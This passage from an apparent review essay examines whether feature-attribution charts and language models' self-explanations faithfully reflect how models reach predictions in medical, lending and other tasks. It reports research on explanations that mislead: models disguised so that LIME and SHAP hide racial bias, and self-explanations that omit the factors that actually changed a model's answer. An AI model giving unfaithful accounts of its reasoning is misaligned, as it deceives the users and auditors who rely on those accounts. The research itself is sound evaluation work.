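| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of B | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Output if an applicant with both loses one | 0 | 1 | ½ |

In the "both" model, whichever factor comes first adds nothing and the second adds 1, while in the "either" model the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor one half in both models, so their charts are identical. But if an applicant loses her job, the "both" model rejects her and the "either" model still approves her. A reader who reads the bars literally will probably assume the third model, in which losing a factor lowers the output by exactly the length of its bar.

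Leaving out one factor at a time does distinguish the three models. It gives each factor a contribution of 1 in the "both" model, 0 in the "either" model and ½ in the third. But these contributions sum to 2, 0 and 1, although the output rises by 1 in all three models. Naudot and colleagues use the "both" case to prove that the contributions from this method may not sum to the change in output.

The chart could also show the interaction between two factors next to the bars. The interaction is the output with both factors, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. It is +1, −1 and 0 for the three models. With ten factors there are 45 pairwise interactions, plus those among three or more factors. A chart with ten bars summarises 1,024 possible outputs, so some very different models will have the same chart.

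### What replaces a missing factor?

A factor's contribution compares the output with and without it, so the result depends on what "without" means.

In PRISM's tables, a factor that matches the reference case gets zero, so changing the reference case changes which factors get zero. When Nan and colleagues estimated whether people earned over $50,000, their reference case was a married person, and never having married contributed −0.41 for one person in their examples. With an unmarried reference case, that contribution would be zero and being married would presumably contribute positively, even though the model would be the same.

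The choice of reference case can have a large effect on the contributions. Sarpong and Commey cite work on Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each factor along a path from the reference case to the actual one. In that work, replacing a reference of zeros with the average case could reverse the sign of most contributions for the same model and input. They argue that this is correct behaviour, because each reference case corresponds to a different question, and they blame anyone who hides the reference case or presents one chart as the only right one. This is convincing as long as the reader can see the reference case, which a bar labelled "married: 0" does not show.

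PRISM avoids the word "unknown" in its tables because it can raise the estimated risk. The same effect can shrink a factor's bar. Suppose a model estimates a 5 percent risk when the prompt doesn't mention blood pressure, 8 percent when it lists blood pressure as unknown, and 10 percent when it mentions hypertension. Hypertension contributes +0.75 compared with the prompt that omits blood pressure, but only +0.24 compared with the one that lists it as unknown. The second bar is two-thirds shorter, even though the patient and her diagnosis are the same.

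Omitting the factor is not neutral either, since the rest of the prompt can reveal it. If the prompt mentions tablets for high blood pressure, adding the diagnosis may change the prediction little. Researchers who explain conventional models face a similar choice between filling in values from randomly chosen people and using only values that fit the other factors. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds that random values can produce inconsistent cases, while values that fit can blur the difference between linked factors that the model treats differently.

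In the extreme case, two factors always go together and the model uses only one of them. Random values give all the credit to the factor the model uses, while fitting values split it equally, because knowing either factor is enough to predict the output. Random values are therefore better for checking whether the model uses a particular factor, but leaving a line out of a prompt is probably closer to using fitting values.

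Random values and fixed reference cases can also produce descriptions of people who could not exist. If an applicant of 60 has spent 35 years in her job and the reference case is 25 years old, some of the background sets will describe a 25-year-old with 35 years in the same job. Sarpong and Commey point out that a conventional model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them is extrapolation. A language model might respond as if the description contained a typing error, and in both cases the output is still included in the average.

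#### Factors made from text

When factors are extracted from text, they can vary from one run to the next. Nan and colleagues describe extracting factors from a long report as highly random, with a large effect on the estimate, so for the apple forecasts they repeated the whole process ten times and averaged the estimates.

Their charts show how hard it can be to interpret a bar that represents a whole paragraph. The cost summaries for Honeycrisp and Granny Smith apples both report that labour makes up about 60 percent of production costs and that fertiliser prices rose 92 percent in a decade. Both also mention falling apple prices. Yet costs contributed +0.26 to the forecast of a price rise for Honeycrisp and −0.37 for Granny Smith. Either sign is defensible, since high costs may push prices up and falling prices may continue to fall, but the bar doesn't show which sentence the model responded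 to.

The number of pieces also affects which factor looks most important. Suppose a news report contributes 0.9 and a separate demand forecast contributes 0.5, so the report ranks first. If three factors each repeat the report's content, they split the 0.9 into 0.3 each, and the demand forecast ranks first instead.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that using a factor's bar to predict how the estimate would change if that factor changed can be no better than guessing. For example, a long bar for age may not tell a doctor whether the estimate would be higher if the patient were a year older. The main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the bars add up. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor, each bar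 depends only on its own factor's function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

Suppose a model has only one factor, age, and the reference case is 40 and the patient is 82. Because the bars must add up to the difference in log-odds between the two, the bar for age equals the log-odds at 82 minus the log-odds at 40, say 1.17. One model's estimate might rise steadily with age, while another's might rise until 75 and then fall slightly. If the two models agree at 40 and at 82, they have the same bar, but an extra year raises the first model's estimate and lowers the second's. Conversely, two models that agree at every age from 77 to 87 will have different bars if they disagree at 40.

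Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible in a sufficiently flexible class of models. For any length of bar and any behaviour near the patient, some model in the class has both. They then consider a user with a rule for reading the bars, such as "if the bar is above 0.5, the estimate rises with age". Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it avoids a false alarm when it is absent, each taken for the model where the rule does worst. The theorem is that

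specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the bars alone can guarantee more than chance.

The theorem concerns small changes to factors with many possible values, such as age or blood glucose, and requires a reference case outside the range of those changes. It doesn't apply to a yes-or-no factor such as hypertension, where the problem is the one with "both" and "either". It also excludes linear models, whose behaviour the bars show exactly. Because the theorem is about the worst case, the bars could still be informative for the models people actually use.

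Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on five tables and three sets of images. They trained ten networks for each dataset and used the bars for 20 cases to judge whether raising a factor would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the factor at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only near the case sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. A language model's estimates may be smoother or more erratic than these networks' outputs. PRISM's glucose bars didn't rise steadily with glucose, which is a reason not to assume that a language model's estimates are smooth.

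The paper's remedy is to change the input and look at the output. For a deterministic model whose output never changes faster than its input, n random tries will detect a change of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

Five tries give a 92 percent probability of finding out whether a 5 percent change in one factor can move the output by 1 percent. Searching ten factors together takes far more tries, about 20,000 by Bilodeau and colleagues' estimate, because the change might appear only in a particular combination. That search would take more than two and a half hours per patient at the speed PRISM achieved with GPT-4.1-mini, while testing one factor would take seconds.

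A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), proves that when factors are strongly correlated, no ranking of them across a whole dataset can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that contributions add up. If two equally good models rely on correlated factors in opposite orders, a ranking without ties that stays the same for both must be unfaithful to one of them.

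For example, a credit model might use income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, each factor might rank first about half the time. A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings of this kind in 68 percent of them. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable and reports ties where factors are interchangeable, but the result describes a group of models rather than the one the lender uses. People who prompt a language model don't retrain it, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but they may see something similar when a provider replaces the model with a new version.

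### When methods disagree

Someone who doubts a chart might check it with a second method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of them counted it as disagreement when the methods picked different top factors, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They didn't expect the numbers to match.

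Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One came from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. For a neural network trained on its seven factors, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word was a factor. Among the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than a tenth of the time. On images, however, KernelSHAP agreed closely with LIME when both worked with the same large regions. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for altered copies of the case.

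In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting charts and chose which to rely on. In 86 percent of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these disagreements are not errors, because the methods answer different questions. In the lender's "both" model, for example, Shapley values give each factor ½, leaving out one factor gives each 1, and both results are correct. They suggest checking that the two methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same factors, and treat missing factors the same way, with the same reference case. The next step is to measure how much of the difference comes from sampling. Only the remaining difference counts as a real disagreement. This is good advice for researchers, but a doctor with a single chart can't follow it, or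 know that another legitimate method would have put a different factor first.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Someone who rents a finished language model can't do this. Agreement also would not prove that the charts were right, since two methods can make the same mistake. The paper is neutral on how valuable explanations are and treats them as one signal among several.

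### Charts that hide a model's behaviour

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can also mislead people deliberately, by disguising a model that decides purely by race or gender so that these two popular methods make it look harmless.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result on the COMPAS data and, as a defence, tried multiplying each factor's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combination exposed the bias in more cases than either method alone. However, they tested it only against disguises designed for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need one designed for the combination. Sarpong and Commey recommend asking the model only about realistic cases, but this requires another model to generate them, and someone has to check that model too.

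A lender's charts are therefore weak evidence that its model ignores race. A regulator would do better to choose the test cases and query the model herself.

### Questions that the bars can answer

The strongest defence of factor charts is that they provide answers to narrow questions, such as whether the model uses a factor at all, though people use them to answer broader ones.

Because idle factors get zero, a factor whose bar is clearly larger than the random variation cannot be idle. If race has such a bar in a loan chart, the model's answer changed with race in at least one combination of factors, and the lender has a reason to investigate. But a factor with a bar of zero may not be idle, because a factor that adds 0.5 for some background sets and subtracts 0.5 for others can average out to zero while affecting every answer.

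The bars are also useful for comparisons. *Shapley in Context* argues that Shapley values with a fixed reference case preserve several principles that financial experts expect of an explanation. It says they allow sensible comparisons between factors within a model and between models for the same factor, which helps banks manage the risks of using language models. A bank could calculate the chart before and after an update, with identical prompts and reference cases. If the bar for income shrank by more than the random variation, the bank would know that the model now treated income differently. But the model could also change without changing the chart, because a model that needs both factors has the same chart as one that needs either.

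Many users have a more specific question, such as whether this patient's estimate would fall if she didn't have hypertension. Answering it requires running two prompts, one with the diagnosis and one without, enough times to average out random variation.

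## Can the model itself say which factors mattered?

PRISM needs 200 rated records to compute the chart for one stroke patient. Many tools instead ask the model which factors mattered, which takes one more line in the prompt. The reply is a self-explanation, the model's own statement of which factors led to its answer. It may be a paragraph of reasons, a ranked list or a set of weights. A tool can draw the weights as a chart that looks just like a computed one.

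One worry is that a language model can write a sensible explanation of any stroke estimate, because its training text contains many explanations of strokes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model has no access to the process that generates its output, which would make its explanation an informed guess. Several groups have tested whether self-explanations are more than informed guesses.

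### Checking an explanation against a similar case

Reading a model's explanation of one answer should make someone better at predicting its answers in other cases. If a model answers that a 62-year-old patient has heart disease and gives her age as the main reason, it may well give a different answer for an otherwise identical 42-year-old.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They used seven sets of questions with two possible answers. Six sets asked about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes over $50,000 and customers opening a savings deposit. The seventh asked which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. From each set they took 1,000 pairs of similar cases. Outside the car dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from the original dataset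 and differed in at most two factors, so the test contained no impossible people. For each pair, the test works like this:

1. The model answers the question for the original case, explains its answer and lists the most important factors.
2. An observer, which is another language model, sees the original case, the answer and the similar case, and predicts the model's answer for the similar case.
3. The observer makes the prediction again with the explanation in view.
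4. The researchers put the similar case to the model and check both predictions.

They tested 18 models in this way, with five observers, and summarised the results as the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the share of predictions observers get right without the explanation, and A₁ is the share they get right with it. The gain is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if observers do better without it. With GPT-5.2, the explanations raised observers' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, cutting errors by about 35 percent.

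| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | Every observer wrong despite the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

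All 18 models had a positive gain overall. The lowest and highest were both from small models, 11 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B and 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Within the Qwen family the gain rose steadily with size, but the large commercial models showed no such trend, and letting them reason for longer made little difference. The subject mattered more, with an average gain across all models of 43 percent for diabetes and only 6 percent for the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30 percent on the dilemmas, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations.

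Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests of this kind because a model's answers vary at random and with small changes in wording. Mayne and colleagues checked both effects. They asked two models the questions many times and calculated the gain for an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. It would have been 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, so randomness explains only a minority of the errors that remained. With three different wordings of the prompt, the gain for Qwen 3 32B was between 26 and 30 percent.

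A more serious limitation for factor charts is that the test detects only changes from one answer to the other. If a model answers "yes" when its estimate is above 50 percent, the test misses a factor that raises the estimate from 5 to 40 percent. The results are therefore little help in judging whether a bar has the right length.

### Explanations that misled every observer

The last column of the table counts the explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. Across the models, these made up roughly 5 to 15 percent. Some observers might have been wrong without the explanation too, so the column probably overstates how often the explanation caused the error.

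In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. She was white, had never married and worked full-time as an executive manager. The explanation called her occupation "the most critical element" and also discussed her age, hours and education, and the pay gap between men and women. It didn't mention her race or marital status. The similar case was a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours, age range and education. Since her occupation was the same, observers expected another "yes", but the model answered "no".

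Two factors changed at once, so we can't tell whether race, marital status or the combination made the difference. The model also answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part. Race was not a typical cause of misleading explanations. On the income questions, they were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but about one and a half times as common when education did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to put complicated factors into words and are not systematically hiding social bias. This is reassuring about explanations on average, but one that leaves out race is only weak evidence that the model ignores it, as is a computed chart.

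The car dilemmas produced a clearer contradiction. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that a car should not actively swerve into people. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

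Any sensible comment on the case might help an observer, so a gain doesn't prove that a model has special information about itself. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 percent for Gemma 3. For the other three families, it fell by 2 to 3 percentage points.

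Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about itself that outsiders lack. The difference is statistically clear in all five families. But about nine-tenths of the gain remains when a different model writes the explanation, so the observers mostly learned how a capable model would justify that answer, whichever model had given it.

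The remaining tenth can matter. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had only just joined, while Claude's stressed low pay for her age and education. For a similar employee who had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 switched to "no" and Claude stayed with "yes". All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from that model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

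Part of the gain also comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent with it. The two strongest observers gained only about 5 points of accuracy, while the others gained 11 or 12, so a better-informed reader may have less to learn from a self-explanation.

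Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no privileged access. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

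They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behaviour, each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. In a related test, trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had only read the conversation. They also trained the models to write explanations, but these helped weak observers and misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are small, so larger models may still have some privileged access, but the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured in larger models was only a few points.

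*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test that also included computed attributions. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3 to 4.5 points, while quoting the sentence with the highest computed attribution raised it by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attributions as fluent prose, the improvement shrank to about 2 points, so a chart of attributions may become less useful when a language model puts it into words.

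Step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering helped most, by 18 to 24 points. Much of this gain came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, since Llama's reasoning still added 18 points when GPT-5 mini used it to predict the other models. But on the yes-or-no questions about patients and employees, observers learned more from the Qwen models' short explanations than from their reasoning, which was about five times as long.

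### Asking for the weights

It's hard to check a model's report of how much each factor mattered when nobody knows the true weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by training models on choices based on weights the researchers had set themselves. They invented 100 decision makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision maker, without showing the models the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense could not help the models guess his weights.

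The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and learned weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Which model reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
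| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, also trained on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The near-zero correlations in the top row rule out the possibility that the models were guessing from general knowledge. Training on correct reports also improved the models' reports about choices for which they had been given no random weights. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

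This is the best evidence that a self-explanation can carry information about the model itself, though it is unclear how the models did it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions without inspecting their own workings. The accuracy is also modest for a chart of factor weights. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29 percent of the variation in the real ones, and a correlation of 0.75 means they account for about 56 percent. Many bars would have the wrong length, and some would point the wrong way.

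Outside such experiments, the weights that models report can look strange. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026), models estimated patients' risk of hospitalisation and often gave clinically irrelevant details weights as large as those for real clinical signs. Adding irrelevant details also made the risk scores less stable for most combinations of model and prompt, so some of the strange weights may have been faithful reports from models that did rely on those details.

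*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared the factors that models cited with measurements of what drove their answers. A factor is necessary if the answer would change without it, and sufficient if it can produce the answer. When models recommended advisers for clients, each described by 18 features, they most often cited the features that mattered most. When they screened prompts for risks, the factors they cited matched the measurements much less closely. The paper calls self-explanations "useful but inconsistent" as signals of reliability, and the results differed between models as well as between tasks.

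Users may also want to set the weights, such as by telling a model to ignore an applicant's credit history. He et al. tested how well this works by changing a factor's value with and without an instruction to ignore it. With Qwen 3 32B, the instruction removed only 6 to 41 percent of the factor's influence, depending on how they obtained the probability. In their own system, IDEA, they could remove a factor completely by editing the weights. An instruction to ignore credit history therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it, and a statement in the model's answer that credit history doesn't count calls for the same caution.

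### Asking what would change the answer

A patient whom a model rates "high risk" may prefer to ask what would have made the rating "low risk". Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can answer this kind of question. A decision boundary separates the cases that get one answer from those that get the other. To find it, the researchers built three small tables containing every combination of a few factors. One table listed 1,600 houses that differed in floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model predicted whether each would sell for more than $1.5 million. Once they had a model's answers for the whole table, the researchers could look up the smallest change that would reverse any of them.

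They then asked seven models to alter each case so that their answer would change. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but it changed far more than necessary. On average it overshot the nearest successful change by 16 percent of the largest possible distance for incomes, 42 percent for houses and 50 percent for heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive enough, it proposed the largest house in the table 46 percent of the time. That reverses the answer, but a user can learn almost nothing from it about where the answer changes.

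When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often proposed changes that were too small to reverse the answer. On the income table, the share that reversed it fell from 97 to 36 percent on average. Across all tables and models, only 15 percent of the proposals were the smallest change that worked, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any table. Random variation was not the main reason for the failures, since 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

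A patient with a blood pressure of 135 might therefore hear that 110 would have put her at low risk when 130 would have been enough, or that 133 would have been enough when it wouldn't have.

Later results for large models are more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with one billion to more than 70 billion parameters to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text.

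However, closeness in text is a weak test of whether a change is small. Replacing "terrible" with "great" alters one word but moves a review far past the boundary between negative and positive. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for the nearest edit that would have worked. A model could therefore do well in their study and still overshoot as badly as o3 did with houses.

They also found that telling the models to identify the key evidence before editing made the self-explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that human readers had marked, but they reversed the classification less often.

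### Averages and single cases

A bank that analyses thousands of self-explanations can benefit from them even if many are wrong. If they often mention postcodes, for example, the bank has good reason to test whether postcodes affect its decisions. But an applicant who reads only her own explanation can't reliably tell whether it is misleading. Even with GPT-5.2's explanations, observers mispredicted the answer in 18% of similar cases.

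The model's stated confidence gives some indication of how useful its explanations are. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 at medium confidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* nevertheless warns that an average measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

The tests date from January 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones covered. Among the commercial models, neither size nor longer reasoning brought a clear improvement, so greater capability alone is little reason to expect newer models to be more faithful. Training may help more. In Olmo 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the gain rose during the later stages of training and reached 34 percent in the final version of the largest reasoning model.

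As with computed charts, the surest check is to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost Karvonen and colleagues one or two dollars. Self-explanations are still useful for choosing what to test, because they may include a factor that nobody had considered and that would therefore be missing from a computed chart, which covers only factors listed beforehand.

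## If the chart is faithful, is the prediction more likely to be right?

Running a prompt with and without a factor shows how the model uses that factor, but not whether the model is right about the patient. Suppose the +1.64 for hypertension in the stroke chart is perfectly faithful, but the correct figure for women like this one is +0.80. Her estimated risk should be 23 percent instead of 41. The chart accurately describes how the model reached the wrong estimate, but few readers would notice the mistake, because they know that hypertension raises the risk of stroke but not by how much.

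Charts can also look equally sensible whether the model predicts well or badly. PRISM's bars fit well-known patterns for both loan default and heart disease, but Nan and colleagues found that PRISM ranked borrowers much less accurately than heart patients.

### The model and the world

Afroogh and colleagues write that explainable AI by default explains "the model, not the world", and that terms such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage people to read the charts as if they were about the world. In PRISM's stroke charts, for example, the bars for blood glucose reach +0.98. A doctor might conclude that lowering a patient's glucose would reduce the patient's risk of stroke.

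A faithful chart doesn't necessarily make the prediction more likely to be right, as an invented population of 1,000 people shows. In this population, inactivity causes strokes and raises glucose, but glucose itself has no effect on strokes.

| | Inactive | Active | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 40 strokes in 400 people | 2 strokes in 100 people | 42 in 500 (8.4%) |
| Normal glucose | 10 strokes in 100 people | 8 strokes in 400 people | 18 in 500 (3.6%) |

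If a model receives each person's glucose but not their activity, its best estimates of stroke risk are 8.4 percent for people with high glucose and 3.6 percent for those without it, a difference of 0.90 in log-odds. A faithful chart shows a bar of +0.90 for high glucose, and the estimates are well calibrated. But a drug that lowered glucose without making anyone more active would prevent no strokes. Inactivity is a confounder, meaning that it causes both high glucose and strokes. If the model also received activity and used it correctly, the bar for glucose would shrink to zero. This correction is possible only for confounders that someone has thought of and recorded.

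A similar misreading could have killed patients in a well-known hospital case. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction matched the hospital records because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A faithful chart would have shown a negative bar for asthma. The network was right about who would die under the usual care, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept asthma patients' risk low.

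It also matters when the factors were measured. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) trained models to identify which of 233 patients were in remission after weight-loss surgery. The best model had an AUROC of 0.889. Its most important factors by Shapley value included weight regain, body mass index and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. However, eight of the 15 factors, including current HbA1c, were measured at the same follow-up as the outcome, and they defined remission as a low HbA1c without diabetes drugs. With only the seven factors they classed as preoperative, the best AUROC was 0.707.

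Algeffari and colleagues warn that their full model describes patients' current state and can't establish causes. Weight regain may have brought the diabetes back, or the diabetes may have returned first and its treatment caused the weight gain. A surgeon deciding whether to operate can't use the chart anyway, because nobody knows yet how much weight the patient will regain.

### How much evidence is a sensible chart?

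A sensible-looking chart is evidence that a prediction is correct only as far as such charts are rarer when the prediction is wrong. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

odds after seeing a sensible chart = odds before × (share of right predictions with a sensible chart) / (share of wrong predictions with a sensible chart)

Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right 70 percent of the time. Its charts look sensible for 90 percent of the right predictions and 85 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, 630 are right and have a sensible chart, and 255 are wrong and have a sensible chart. So 630 of the 885 predictions with sensible charts are right, or 71 percent. Seeing a sensible chart should therefore raise a reader's confidence from 70 percent by about one percentage point.

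The result depends mainly on how often wrong predictions come with sensible charts. The table keeps the other two figures the same.

| Wrong predictions with a sensible chart | Confidence after a sensible chart | Confidence after an odd chart |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 85% | 71% | 61% |
| 60% | 78% | 37% |
| 30% | 88% | 25% |

For a sensible chart to make the reader 90 percent confident in a prediction, only about 23 percent of the wrong predictions could have sensible charts. In the 85 percent row, an odd chart is more informative than a sensible one, but only 115 of the 1,000 charts look odd, and 70 of those accompany right predictions.

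These shares are invented, and the experiments by Nan and colleagues don't measure the real ones. But there are reasons to think the two shares are often close. Much of what makes a stroke chart look sensible is the same for every patient, since hypertension raises the estimate for people who will have a stroke and people who won't. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which even untrained models received reassuring explanations. Right predictions can also come with odd explanations. PRISM's chart for a healthy woman of 29 had a surprisingly long bar for glucose, but its estimate was 1.2 percent and she had no stroke. In a study of news claims that Afroogh and colleagues cite, 25 percent of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for a correct verdict.

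A stroke tool gives probabilities, so we have to compare groups of patients. Among patients with estimates near 41 percent, we can check whether those with odd charts have strokes more or less often than those with sensible ones. If about 41 in 100 have a stroke in both groups, how sensible the chart looks doesn't help predict strokes beyond what the estimate already provides.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a related test for language models that explain people's choices. Wang asks whether a weaker system, such as one that predicts the choice and then attaches a plausible story, could pass the same evaluation. If it could, passing is not evidence that the model has found the real reason. The equivalent for a stroke tool would be to draw charts from a deliberately bad model and ask doctors to distinguish them from the real charts. If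 the doctors can't, a sensible-looking chart shouldn't reassure them.

### Three ways a chart could earn trust

**A faithful chart can expose a factor that should not count.** A doctor who sees a negative bar for asthma can set that prediction aside. Suppose a bad factor shows up in 100 of the 1,000 predictions above, and 80 of those are wrong. If users discard all 100, accuracy rises from 70 percent for the full set to about 76 percent for the remaining 900, which gives users a good reason to trust those predictions.

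This works only if the chart is faithful. Otherwise, users will discard the wrong predictions. Afroogh and colleagues mention a criminal justice model that an explanation linked to race, although the model more likely relied on age, which was correlated with race in the data. The user must also know which factors don't belong, and that depends on the decision. The asthma bar is fine for forecasting deaths under the usual care but dangerous for choosing whom to treat. A fault that nobody suspects is harder to find. If a scan-reading model responds to an imaging artefact, a radiologist may look at the highlighted area and see diseased tissue.

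**The chart can show that the model lacks something the user knows.** The ten factors in the stroke chart don't include previous strokes. If a doctor knows that the 82-year-old woman recently had a minor stroke, and believes that this triples her odds, she can add 1.1 to the log-odds and raise the estimate from 41 to 68 percent. This works only if the chart lists everything the model received. The doctor also has to know roughly how much the missing fact matters and how much the other factors already reflect it, since people who have had a stroke are more likely to have hypertension.

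For this purpose, a plain list of the inputs would do nearly as well as a chart. The bars become useful when the doctor and the model disagree. Hatherley and colleagues describe a "reconciliation problem" in which doctors who don't understand how a system reached its output can't rationally resolve a disagreement with it. A doctor whose estimate is 20 percent can use the bars to check whether the model lacks a fact she has or gives a factor more weight than she considers right. If the difference is in the weight, she still needs evidence that hers is better.

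**A faithful chart can help the user predict the model's output in similar cases.** In an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues cite this experiment and argue that a doctor with this ability has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its outputs.

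This requires the most from both the chart and the user. The bars must show how the prediction changes when a factor changes slightly, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that Shapley values can't guarantee this. The user also needs to know the right answer in some of the nearby cases, perhaps from a published risk table for women aged 72 and 62. Otherwise, she may learn to predict the model's mistakes without recognising them as mistakes.

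Each of these ways of catching errors relies on knowledge that the user brings to the chart, and experiments are needed to test whether people do so in practice.

### Track record or reasons?

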